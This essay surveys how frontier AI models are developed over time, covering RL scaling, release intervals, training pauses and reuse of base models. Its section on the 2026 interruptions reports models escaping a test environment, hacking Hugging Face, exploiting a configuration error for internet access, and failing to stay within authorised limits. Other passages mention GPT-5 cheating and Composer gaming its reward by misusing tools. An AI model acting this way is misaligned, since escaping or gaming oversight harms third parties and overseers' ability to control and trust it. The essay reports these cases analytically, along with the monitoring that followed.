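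Model size also mattered. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), a survey, reports that a large mixture-of-experts model in the study outperformed an 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the RL compute. Developers therefore can't assume that a curve fitted to one base model will hold for the next.

The forecast extended the compute only twofold, so it could be made only after half the run was complete. Developers can forecast much further ahead in pretraining, where the prediction of GPT-4's loss extended the compute at least 10,000-fold. The held-out problems were also the same kind as the training problems, so the curve doesn't predict how well the model will do on other work.

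Later work suggests that the ceiling is hard to estimate. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that most RL runs end long before progress levels off. Several teams have therefore used a simpler formula in which every doubling of compute adds the same amount to the score. Scores can't keep rising this way forever, since no success rate can exceed 100%, but in tests this formula and the one with a ceiling both fitted the existing data almost perfectly. A developer therefore can't tell from a good fit whether progress is about to level off. The forecasts were reliable up to about twice the compute in mathematics, and less reliable in coding and planning.

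Small tests may also save less time in RL. A smaller model generates each token faster, but a task that involves running an hour-long program takes at least an hour with any model. On such tasks, each round of experiments can last almost as long with a small model as with a large one, and a short test contains few updates.

### Failures that appear only at scale

Even accurate forecasting methods depend on the large run working as intended. In the GPT-3 experiment by Yang and colleagues, 366 of the 467 small runs finished without diverging, yet the first attempts at the full-size model diverged repeatedly. The team found that some numbers in the gradient calculation had become too small for the 16-bit format and turned into zeros. The transferred settings were more aggressive than GPT-3's original ones, which probably contributed to the problem. Switching to a 32-bit format solved it.

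OpenAI prepared for such surprises before training GPT-4.5. Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a set of machine-made notes with quotations from the recorded discussion, describes work that began about a year before the run and included several very large "de-risking" runs. According to TIMEWELL's summary of the same discussion, OpenAI started from the known, stable design of GPT-4 and added changes one at a time. It wanted to find out whether each improvement persisted as models grew, since some benefits shrink or reverse at larger scales.

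Large tests can delay development because the developer may need one test's result before deciding on the next change. On the same cluster, a test with a tenth of the compute of a 90-day run takes nine days. A test with a thousandth of the compute takes only about two hours but reveals less about the large run.

Despite this preparation, OpenAI started the run with known problems, because fixing them all first would have delayed it too long. The team considered it very unlikely that any large run would start without bugs. Hardware failures were much more common early in the run than later, and some parts of the design scaled differently than the team had expected. At first, progress was so slow that the run was estimated to finish in two years. Fixing problems while the model trained reduced that estimate to a practical length.

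While training GPT-4.5, OpenAI's team had several seemingly unrelated problems and voted on the likely cause. The correct answer, a bug in a simple PyTorch summation function, got the fewest votes. The bug was on a path through the code that few other users reached, and it caused a crash only once every hundred or thousand steps, which would have been easy to dismiss. Weights & Biases, which makes tools for tracking training runs, says in *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* that the bug had been silently producing wrong results. Fixing it solved all the problems at once.

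A small test could easily miss such a bug. Suppose an error occurs once every thousand steps on 100,000 chips and is equally likely on each chip. On 100 chips, it would occur about once every million steps, and most small tests run for far fewer. Testing for rare errors therefore takes a lot of computation in total, even if no single model needs to be large.

Monitoring the run doesn't remove the uncertainty either. One team member guessed that when something looked very bad, it turned out to be fine about half the time. Stopping at every warning would waste days, but ignoring a real one could waste much more. Experience does make a model of a given size easier to train, and the team thought it could now retrain a model like GPT-4 with far fewer people.

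Small models can reproduce some of the training instabilities of large ones. In *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (2023), Wortsman, Liu and colleagues studied two known problems. In one, the values that attention uses to compare tokens grow too large. In the other, the values from which the model calculates its output probabilities drift away from their normal range. Both problems appeared in small models at higher learning rates, and the remedies used in large models also worked in the small ones.

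Testing on small models lets researchers study in hours a problem that would otherwise interrupt a run lasting months. One remedy for instability, which keeps the attention values in a normal range, also made training more stable in experiments by Mlodozeniec and colleagues. Wortsman and colleagues could sometimes predict an instability before it happened by tracking how values inside the model grew with its size. But researchers have to know which values to track. The K2-Horizon team also trained smaller versions of its model, but found no useful early warning of the largest one's loss spikes.

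## The time between model generations and how it is spent

A "new generation" of AI models can mean either a model released under a new name or a newly pretrained base model. A developer has to wait for a pretraining run only if it wants a new base model, since it can make a new release by training an old base model further.

### What version numbers hide

The base models of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3 seem to differ more than those of GPT-4 and GPT-5, although the names suggest the opposite. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), reports the loss of 13 OpenAI models on the company's own code, which it had kept out of training. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and began to improve with GPT-5.3.

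He also notes that GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 have a similar loss, although OpenAI released them 14 months apart. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, GPT-4.5 scores 138 and GPT-5.5 scores 159. Most of that difference must have come from something other than better text prediction. Mowshowitz credits later training and the shift to reasoning models for most of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025.

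Two models with the same loss don't necessarily share a base model. OpenAI could have pretrained a new, smaller model that predicts text as well as the old one and costs less to run. The measurements may also be flawed. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can alter the loss per token even if the model is no better. Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI tested on only a small amount of text.

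If the loss curve is right, OpenAI's base models have improved much faster in 2026. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the curve. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. That drop of about 0.08 would take more than three and a half years at the old rate and about six months at the new one. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) takes the same curve as evidence that pretraining still brings gains.

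OpenAI attributes the speed-up mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power and only partly to automation. The short gaps between base models in 2026 therefore depend on work that began much earlier.

### Release intervals

The table gives the time between selected releases and compares it with a 90-day training run. Most of the dates come from Epoch AI's list. AFP reported the first release of GPT-6 Astra, and Reuters reported the first release of Claude Opus 5.5. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) gives the November dates.

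| From | To | Days | Number of 90-day runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (14 March 2023) | GPT-5 (7 August 2025) | 877 | 9.7 |
| GPT-5 (7 August 2025) | GPT-6 Astra (3 September 2026) | 392 | 4.4 |
| GPT-5.1 (13 November 2025) | GPT-5.2 (11 December 2025) | 28 | 0.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra (3 September 2026) | GPT-6.2 Astra (17 November 2026) | 75 | 0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (24 November 2025) | Claude Opus 4.6 (5 February 2026) | 73 | 0.8 |
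| Claude Opus 5 (24 July 2026) | Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September 2026) | 60 | 0.7 |

OpenAI released GPT-5.1 through GPT-5.6 between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. Counting GPT-6 Astra, that is seven releases in 392 days, or one every 56 days on average. Anthropic released five new versions of Claude Opus in the 302 days after Opus 4.5, or one every 60 days.

When releases are frequent, each one looks like a smaller advance. GPT-5 scored 24 points more than GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index, but only 2.5 points more than o3-pro, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) says frequent releases are probably why GPT-5 disappointed some people.

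Model releases became even more frequent in the autumn of 2026. Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), a Hindi news report, counts 12 major models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta between 7 October and 18 November, and 44 since the start of the year. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, and Google released three Gemini 4 models between 10 and 18 November. Such counts overstate the number of training runs, because Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards.

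A developer can release models more often than once per run length because it works on several at once. On average,

models in development = time to develop one model ÷ time between releases.

A developer that takes 300 days to develop each model and releases one every 56 days has about five in development at any time. A new idea that needs a full development cycle still takes 300 days to reach customers, so the time between releases is a poor guide to how quickly one generation of models could help build the next.

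### The stages of a cycle

Development of a model with a new base passes through roughly seven stages.

| Stage | What it has to wait for | What can happen at the same time |
|---|---|---|
| Building the cluster | Chips, buildings and power | Training on older clusters |
| Collecting data | Little | Every stage up to the end of pretraining |
| Small-scale experiments | Results of earlier experiments | Training of the previous model |
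| Pretraining | A working cluster, chosen settings and enough data to start | Preparation of RL tasks |
| RL | A base model | Tests of unfinished versions |
| Evaluation | A nearly final model, for the last tests | Late RL, for the earlier tests |
| Staged release | Test results | Training of the next model |

Building a much larger cluster can take longer than several training runs. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of all Nvidia chips in use doubles every ten months. A developer with a constant share of it would need 33 months to get ten times as much. The largest training runs have grown faster. Epoch AI estimates that if run length had stayed constant, their compute would have grown by a factor of 3.2 a year, or tenfold about every two years. At that rate, a developer that wants each new base model to use ten times the compute of the last has to wait about two years between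 models, even if every run takes only three months. It can release base models more often if it accepts smaller increases or relies on better algorithms.

GPT-4 is the best-documented example of a complete cycle. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, most of its training data ended in September 2021, and training finished in August 2022. Epoch AI estimates that the run took 95 days, which would put its start around May 2022. OpenAI released the model on 14 March 2023, after about seven months of testing and further improvement. The run took up about 18% of the year and a half between the data cutoff and release, and roughly a third of the time from the start of training to release. Even if pretraining had taken only a day, the rest of the cycle would have taken more than 14 months.

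For GPT-4.5, as mentioned earlier, OpenAI's preparations alone took about a year.

Recent cycles look much shorter, at least from knowledge cutoff to release. The knowledge cutoff is the date after which a model has little or no information about events. TecAdmin gives June 2026 as the cutoff for Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released 19 to 23 weeks later, depending on when in June the data ended. The same gap was about 75 weeks for GPT-4.

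Anthropic may not have completed a whole cycle in five months. Starting a 90-day pretraining run after collecting the last data would have left six to ten weeks for RL, evaluation and release. That is possible, but Anthropic may instead have added recent data late in pretraining or trained an older base model further.

OpenAI overlaps the development of successive models. Pachocki published his chart five days after the release of GPT-6.2 Astra, and the chart already included an internal model with a lower loss. OpenAI had evidently trained enough of the next base model to measure it before Astra's release or soon after.

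The release can also take weeks. OpenAI first gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations on 3 September 2026 and began offering GPT-6 to all ChatGPT users 34 days later, on 7 October. By contrast, FORSMILE's *今週のAIニュース9選* (2026), a Japanese newsletter, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was available on the first day to subscribers on several paid plans and to outside developers. A staged release delays wide use but need not delay research, because the developer's own staff can use a model before anyone else.

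### Most of the chips run experiments

A developer's largest training run usually shares its chips with a lot of other work. Epoch AI concluded from media reports that OpenAI used most of its computing power in 2024 for experiments, rather than for final training runs or serving models to customers.

This has a direct consequence for the length of a run. Suppose a final run uses 10% of the computation that a company's chips can perform in a year, and lasts 90 days. During those days it occupies

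0.10 × 365 ÷ 90 ≈ 41%

of the chips. If the company stopped everything else and used all its chips for the run, it would finish in about 37 days at the same utilization. In this example the run takes three months partly because the company prefers to keep its experiments going.

Diverting chips from experiments for five weeks would delay the next model, and customers would not accept five weeks without service. A company also cannot always combine its chips, which may be of different types or in different places. Still, a developer that urgently wanted one model could probably finish it sooner by postponing experiments, without buying more chips.

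Epoch AI's finding applies to one company in one year, and its "experiments" category may include large test runs and failed attempts at a final model as well as small tests. The balance may also have shifted since 2024, because serving many more customers and doing more RL both take computing power.

### Time for testing

Some evaluation has to wait until the end of a cycle, because early results may not hold for the finished model. Developers can start much of the rest before training ends.

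OpenAI gave unfinished versions of o1, its first series of reasoning models, to outside red teamers, experts who look for dangerous behaviour. They tested several versions from early August to mid-September 2024, according to the system card, a safety report that accompanies a model. OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini on 12 September. This testing lasted about six weeks but probably added little to the schedule because it ran alongside training. The red teamers received versions of the full o1 model from October, at most 11 weeks before its release, which Epoch AI's list dates to 17 December.

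Testing unfinished versions of a model saves time, but the results can become outdated as training continues. If further training makes the model better at hacking, for instance, a test from six weeks earlier will underestimate the danger. Testers therefore have to repeat the important tests on the final version, which they can't do until training ends.

More chips shorten only some tests. A developer can have a model attempt thousands of programming problems at once, but a single task that takes the model a day still takes a day. A trial of whether a model helps beginners with laboratory work lasts as long as the laboratory work. In red teaming, experts need time to explore, and they may need the results of one attempt to think of the next.

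Fixing weaknesses found in testing adds more serial time. In an account of its work with US and UK government institutes, OpenAI describes joint red teaming of its safeguards against biological misuse, with rapid feedback between testers and developers. In each round, a weakness is found and fixed, and the system is tested again. Ten three-day rounds would take a month, however many testers took part.

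AI can speed up some of this work. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes using AI to review GPT-5's reasoning before the model's release in August 2025. The review found many cases of cheating and helped METR judge that the model was unlikely to be performing badly on purpose. METR also relied on OpenAI's answers to a checklist about whether the results could be misleading, and automation at METR would not have produced those answers sooner. METR expects that extending this approach to more capable models will take considerable work, so better automation may only partly offset the growing amount of testing.

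### The interruptions of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Over the following months, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their training for safety reasons.

| Interruption | How it ended |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's RL on its latest models intended for release | Resumed after two weeks, in August |
| OpenAI's largest planned RL run | Started on 28 August |
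| Some of Anthropic's riskier RL environments | Paused for several weeks, according to a company post of 31 August |
| OpenAI's RL and internal use of frontier models | Resumed on 1 October, after 11 days |
| Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Shelved; GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November |

OpenAI's first pause was only partial. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs, evaluations and product work continued. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company used the time to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring. It also stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet, then decided case by case which work could resume. The company says the stricter security caused great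 cost and delays to its frontier research.

OpenAI delayed its largest planned RL run for longer because it wanted evidence from smaller runs first. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) still described the large run as on hold on 26 August, two days before OpenAI started it. Developers normally use small runs to choose settings, but OpenAI also needed these to show that the model would behave safely. This added a serial step between small-scale testing and a large run.

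The September pause began after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments, and they found previously unknown flaws. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI fixed these flaws, tightened network restrictions and improved its systems for monitoring and shutting down models before resuming training. The agents probably shortened the pause, since human testers would have taken longer to search so many systems.

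A company can end such a pause sooner if it doesn't wait for outsiders to check its work. On 22 October, three weeks after OpenAI resumed frontier training, METR and Redwood Research reported several new vulnerabilities from a pilot review of its internal systems earlier in the year. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that OpenAI said it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but that the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

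OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because, in internal tests, it did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do, Reuters reported in September. OpenAI still released the smaller GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September and GPT-6.1 Terra four weeks later. Customers waiting for a better Astra got GPT-6.2 two and a half to seven weeks later than they would have got GPT-6.1 Astra, depending on when in October OpenAI had planned to release it. It isn't clear whether GPT-6.2 is a corrected version of the shelved model or was trained separately.

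### What a delay costs

Whether a pause delays the next release depends on which work it stops. If RL is the last unfinished stage, a two-week pause in RL delays the release by about two weeks. If the model also has to wait three weeks for a security review, the pause may not delay the release at all.

The release dates suggest that the pauses have had a modest effect so far. GPT-6 Astra came out 56 days after GPT-5.6, matching OpenAI's average over the previous year despite the August pause. The next Astra model took 75 days, 19 more than that average. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 after 60 days, its usual interval, despite pausing some of its RL environments. These dates can't show what the companies would have released without the pauses, and delaying a very large run might affect only models released much later.

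Progress on Epoch AI's index gives another rough measure. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. If the two-week pause in August and the 11-day pause in September had each delayed all of OpenAI's progress by their full length, the cost would be about

14 × 25 ÷ 365 ≈ 1 point.

Epoch AI's 90% interval for a single recent model is usually four to six points wide, so the loss would be hard to detect.

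Even a few weeks can matter commercially. In November 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new leading models within ten days of each other. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Gemini 4 Carbon on an independent index of AI models that month. If a developer pauses for two weeks in such a market, a model that would have been the best available may never take the lead.

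The safeguards introduced after the July incident may eventually cause more delay than the pauses did. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitors. On a fixed number of chips, monitored rollouts therefore take 1.2 times as long. If rollouts determine the length of an RL stage, one that would have lasted 70 days takes 84, so every such stage loses as much time as the August pause. A developer can avoid this delay by adding chips, which would have done little to shorten the security reviews.

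Pachocki has proposed that developers deliberately wait between generations. They would agree on limits, based on loss and other measurements, and not cross each one until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. At the rate since February 2026, OpenAI's loss falls by 0.02 in about seven weeks, so limits set 0.02 apart would take effect several times a year. The length of each wait would depend on progress in safety research. Pachocki expects AI to help with that research, but probably not enough for it to keep up with the fastest possible progress in pretraining.

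## Improving a model without training a new one from scratch

A developer with a good base model can release something better without pretraining another one. It can change how people use the model, train it further, or rebuild it and keep most of its parameters. All of these skip at least part of the roughly three months a frontier pretraining run takes, but they can leave the old model's weaknesses in place.

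### Keeping the parameters

The quickest improvements change the parameters slightly or not at all. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed techniques such as better prompts, access to tools, and choosing the best of many attempts. To compare gains on different tests, they converted each into a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a developer would have had to increase training compute to get the same improvement:

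compute-equivalent gain = *C*′ ÷ *C*.

*C* is the compute used to train the original model, and *C*′ is the compute a model without the technique would need to match the improved one.

Toolformer, for instance, is a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute, so tool use gave a gain equivalent to increasing training compute more than 20-fold. Many of the estimates are lower bounds like this one, because the original experiments did not include a model whose performance exactly matched the improved model's.

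| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost (share of training compute) | Cost per use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Asking the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| An agent that plans and learns from its mistakes | Over 10 on a programming test | None | 80 times |
| A second model that picks the best of 100 solutions | Over 26 on a mathematics test | 0.05% | 200 times |
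| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | About 5 in science, over 67 in mathematics | 10% | Unchanged |
| Training to follow instructions (InstructGPT) | Over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many other tests | 0.3% | Unchanged |

Most of the techniques improved the model as much as increasing its training compute more than fivefold would. Frontier training compute has grown about 4.8-fold a year, so a fivefold gain equals roughly a year of growth. Fine-tuning usually used less than 1% of the original training compute, so a cluster that trained the model in 90 days could usually fine-tune it in under a day.

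These numbers overstate the overall benefit, because most of the techniques help with particular tasks, while extra training compute helps with nearly everything. Davidson and colleagues worked from other researchers' published results and had little confidence in any single estimate. Some techniques also reduce the computation needed for training by increasing the computation needed each time the model is used. If each answer takes 100 times as much computation, a company needs 100 times as many chips to serve the same customers.

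The review is now mainly of historical interest, because developers have built much of what it describes into their models. Reasoning models already work step by step without a special prompt and learn to use tools through RL, so applying these techniques again wouldn't produce the same gain.

More recent gains also look large. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 predict text about equally well, but GPT-5.5 scores 21 points higher on Epoch AI's index, which is about a year and a half of progress at the frontier's recent rate. This difference isn't a compute-equivalent gain, because it includes the effects of later training, tools and longer reasoning.

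### Training an existing base further

Pretraining usually ends with a very low learning rate, which helps the model converge but also means that new data hardly changes it. To continue training, a developer has to raise the rate again, which is called re-warming. The higher rate helps the model learn the new data but also disrupts what it learned earlier. Mixing some of the old data into the new reduces this disruption.

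Alternatively, the developer can copy a checkpoint, train the copy at a falling learning rate and release it, while the main run continues from the same checkpoint at the full, constant rate. In the OLMo experiments on batch size, the stage with a falling rate used 50 billion tokens after 608 billion of ordinary pretraining. At that ratio, each release would require extra training equal to about 8% of the training before it.

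Composer 2, a coding model from the software company Cursor, is a well-documented example of continued pretraining. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company started from Kimi K2.5, an open model by Moonshot AI with about a trillion parameters, of which each token uses 32 billion. It then trained the model in four stages:

1. Most of the continued pretraining used data dominated by code, in sequences of 32,000 tokens.
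2. A shorter stage extended the sequences to 256,000 tokens.
3. A brief round of fine-tuning covered selected coding tasks.
4. RL followed, in environments that imitate real sessions in Cursor's code editor.

Cursor also tested whether the benefit of continued pretraining persists after RL. It trained three versions of a smaller, 30-billion-parameter model with different amounts of continued pretraining, then gave each the same fine-tuning data and an identical RL run. Versions with lower loss before RL had higher reward after it. Three checkpoints of one small model are limited evidence, but they suggest that RL alone doesn't make up for a weaker base.

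The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026) quotes a Cursor vice president as saying that only about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 went into training its base model, Kimi K2.5. Training everything from scratch would therefore have taken about a third more compute than Cursor spent.

The saving was smaller still for Composer 2.5, which Cursor built on the same Kimi checkpoint and released 60 days after Composer 2. The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks* reports that 85% of its compute went on additional training and RL. If Cursor calculated this share the same way for both models, Composer 2.5 used about 1.7 times as much total compute as Composer 2. It scored 79.8% on SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test of software engineering, compared with 73.7% for Composer 2.

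Starting from an existing base model saves a fixed amount of training, which matters less as later training grows. But reusing the model also avoids the long preparation for a large pretraining run.

### Which releases share a base

Outsiders often can't tell whether two models share a base. Cursor did not mention Kimi when it released Composer 2, and admitted the connection only after others discovered it. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) credits the discovery to Moonshot employees who had examined the model.

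Cursor's two Composer models are confirmed to share a base model. The evidence for OpenAI is indirect. Loss stayed nearly flat from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, which is consistent with either shared or new base models.

In *What comes next with reinforcement learning*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert expected developers to pretrain less often and run RL for longer. They could then take a checkpoint from the middle of an RL run, add some training for safety and users' preferences, and release it while the run continued. Customers would see frequent improvements without waiting for a new pretraining run.

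Frequent releases since then fit this prediction. The part about pretraining looks less accurate, at least for OpenAI, because its models' loss has fallen much faster since February 2026. RL alone is unlikely to explain the faster fall, since it doesn't train a model to predict ordinary text.

### How far RL can take one base

RL might teach a model to solve new problems, or it might only make the model more reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally. Researchers distinguish the two by giving the model many attempts. If it solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, the probability that it succeeds at least once in *k* attempts is

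pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

A model that solves a hard problem 5% of the time will almost certainly solve it at least once in 100 attempts. If RL raises the model's success rate on an easy problem from 50% to 90% but lowers its rate on the hard one from 5% to zero, the model can solve fewer problems than before, even though its average score has risen.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues reproduced this loss in a tiny experiment (*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, 2026). They pretrained a network to recognise handwritten digits, showing it the most common digit about 16 times as often as the rarest. They then trained it further with RL, giving a reward of 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each wrong one.

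RL on common digits, or on all digits equally, reduced the range of images that the network could classify correctly given several attempts. RL on rare digits first widened that range and then narrowed it, as the network began to forget the common ones. Networks that started RL with random parameters didn't have this problem. The more uneven the pretraining data, the fewer parameters RL changed and the longer the network took to learn the rare digits.

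Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to "lazy" learning, in which the parameters stay so close to their starting values *θ*₀ that a linear approximation describes the trained model well:

*f*(*x*; *θ*) ≈ *f*(*x*; *θ*₀) + ∇*f*(*x*; *θ*₀) · (*θ* − *θ*₀).

The model only recombines the features it learned in pretraining, so how quickly it learns a new task depends on how well those features suit it. The team found signs of this in language models after RL. This is related to loss of plasticity, the tendency of some networks to become worse at learning the longer they train. Earlier work that the team cites found that such a network can end up worse at a new task than one with fresh random parameters.

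Cursor's results are more encouraging. During RL for Composer 2, both the average score and the score for the best of several attempts kept rising, so the model seems to have learned to solve new problems. The two findings are compatible. According to Nguyen and colleagues, RL can extend a model's abilities where the base model is weak, but forgetting can hide the gains in areas it already knows well. Cursor's tasks were long and varied, and it never trained on the same task twice and used more hard tasks as training progressed.

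### Changing the architecture and keeping the parameters

A developer can also enlarge a trained model without changing what it does at first. Suppose a hidden value *h* contributes *vh* to the next layer. The developer adds a second copy of *h* and gives each copy half the original weight:

½*vh* + ½*vh* = *vh*.

The wider layer gives exactly the same output as the original. Small random changes then make the copies differ, so they can learn different things in further training. New inputs are even simpler to add, because their weights can start at zero, which keeps them from affecting the output until training changes those weights.

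Developers can use the same idea to turn a dense model into a mixture-of-experts model. They copy part of each layer several times to make the experts and add a router to choose among them. The experts start out identical, so the router's choice makes no difference and the extra parameters add nothing until further training makes the experts specialise.

Developers can add parts to a trained model that do something its existing parts don't. Composer 2 has additional layers that predict several tokens ahead, which lets it write answers faster. Cursor started these layers with random parameters and trained them to match the main model's predictions, using a checkpoint from the middle of continued pretraining. It then trained the whole model together in the last two stages before RL.

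Distillation trains one model, the student, to match the outputs of another, the teacher. It can transfer abilities even when the two have completely different architectures. The student still needs its own training, but the teacher can give it more information than ordinary text does: a probability for every possible token, rather than only the token that came next. A teacher can also write worked explanations. In the review by Davidson and colleagues, fine-tuning a small model on a larger one's explanations had a compute-equivalent gain of about 10 and used compute equal to 2.5% of the small model's training compute. Distillation is a quick way to get a cheaper model that is nearly as good as the teacher, but it is less useful for producing a better one, since the developer needs the teacher first.

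### OpenAI Five

OpenAI tested inherited parameters over an unusually long period with OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes a run that began in June 2018 and ended in April 2019, shortly after the system beat the world champions. The system trained for 180 days, excluding restarts and returns to earlier versions.

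The team kept changing the system during the run. It experimented with the network and the rewards, added parts of the game it had first left out, and had to adapt the system to new versions of the game. Some changes altered the size of a layer or the meaning of an input, so the old parameters no longer fit.

The team handled these changes with a process it called surgery. Before each change took effect, the team converted the old network into a new one that played equally well, using methods like the copying described above. The conversion was exact where possible and approximate otherwise. The team completed over twenty surgeries, about one every two weeks, and many other attempts failed. Surgery let the team switch to a new version of the game eight days before the match against the champions.

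The system kept improving through these changes. OpenAI reported that the final version won 99.9% of games against the summer 2018 version, which had trained for about a month and a half.

After the match, the team trained a second system, Rerun, from scratch. It used the final network, rewards and game version from the start.

| | OpenAI Five | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Compute (petaflop/s-days) | 770 | 150 |
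| Time | 10 months | 2 months |
| Changes during training | Over 20 surgeries | None |
| Result | Beat the world champions | Won over 98% of games against OpenAI Five |

Rerun was still improving when the team stopped it, while OpenAI Five had levelled off at a lower skill level. Inherited parameters had evidently held the older system back, though the experiment can't show how. Earlier changes may have left the network in a state that further training could not fix, or the team's repeated experiments with its settings may have caused the problem.

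Even so, surgery saved a lot of time. Berner and colleagues estimate that if they had trained from scratch for two months after each of twenty changes, the project would have taken 40 months instead of 10. They call the comparison naive, since they would have made fewer changes if each had required two months of training. The paper also dates Rerun from 18 May to 12 June 2019, which is less than four weeks, but two months is more likely to be right. OpenAI Five averaged about 4.3 petaflop/s-days per day of training, on at least as many machines as Rerun used. At that rate, Rerun's compute would have taken at least 35 days.

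Rerun needed little compute because it used a design that the team had already spent ten months of experiments discovering. Including that earlier run, the better system took 920 petaflop/s-days, of which Rerun itself used 150. Developers of language models can apply both lessons by reusing a base while they are still finding improvements and starting afresh once they have enough. The comparison is limited because OpenAI Five had only 159 million parameters and learned a single game by playing against itself.

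### Updating a model while people use it

Cursor also trains some models on how its customers respond to them. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describes Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and no suggestion 0. If the programmer accepts with probability *p*, a suggestion has an expected reward of

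0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25.

So the model does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%.

Each update needs data from the latest version of the model, so Cursor had to release every new version to customers and collect their responses before the next update. This took one and a half to two hours each time. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions probably hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the model had mainly learned when not to make a suggestion.

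*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor applied the method to Composer in 2026. Cursor collects billions of tokens from customers' sessions, turns customers' reactions into rewards, and updates the model's parameters. It then tests the new version for new weaknesses and releases it to customers if it passes. The whole cycle takes about five hours.

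In a trial with Composer 1.5, customers kept the model's edits 2.28% more often and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and the model responded 10.3% faster. These gains are useful but much smaller than those from one Composer model to the next.

A five-hour cycle is also slow for RL. If each cycle makes one update, 1,000 updates take about seven months. INTELLECT-3's RL made 58 updates a day, fast enough to make 1,000 in about 17 days. More chips would speed up the calculations but wouldn't make customers react sooner. Composer usually gets a reaction within an hour of suggesting an edit, and Jackson and colleagues expect this wait to grow as models work alone for hours on longer tasks.

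Live training also gives the model chances to exploit mistakes in the reward. At first, Cursor discarded attempts in which Composer misused a tool, so the model learned to misuse tools deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail. Later, it learned to avoid risky edits by asking questions, because it couldn't be penalised for code it hadn't written. Cursor fixed both problems by changing the reward.

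### Learning on the job

Cursor's models learn from thousands of people at once, but they don't learn one person's job the way a new employee does. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) argues that continual learning of the kind an employee does is the main thing missing from AI. Developers pay experts to build training tasks for web browsers, spreadsheets and other common tools. Patel argues that this effort would be pointless if models could soon learn such skills on their own, and that human-level AI is not close if they can't.

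Patel gives the example of a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a certain kind of cell. An AI researcher told her that training a model to do it would be easy. Patel replies that every laboratory prepares its slides differently, and that most jobs involve many small judgements like this each day, too many for anyone to build a training run for each.

Patel expects progress on continual learning to be gradual and thinks human-level learning may take another five to ten years. He doubts that the first company to make progress will pull far ahead, because competitors will copy the method. He also expects diminishing returns from experience, because the millionth copy of an AI consultant will see little that the others haven't.

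Several replies to an earlier Patel essay appear in Mowshowitz's *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*:

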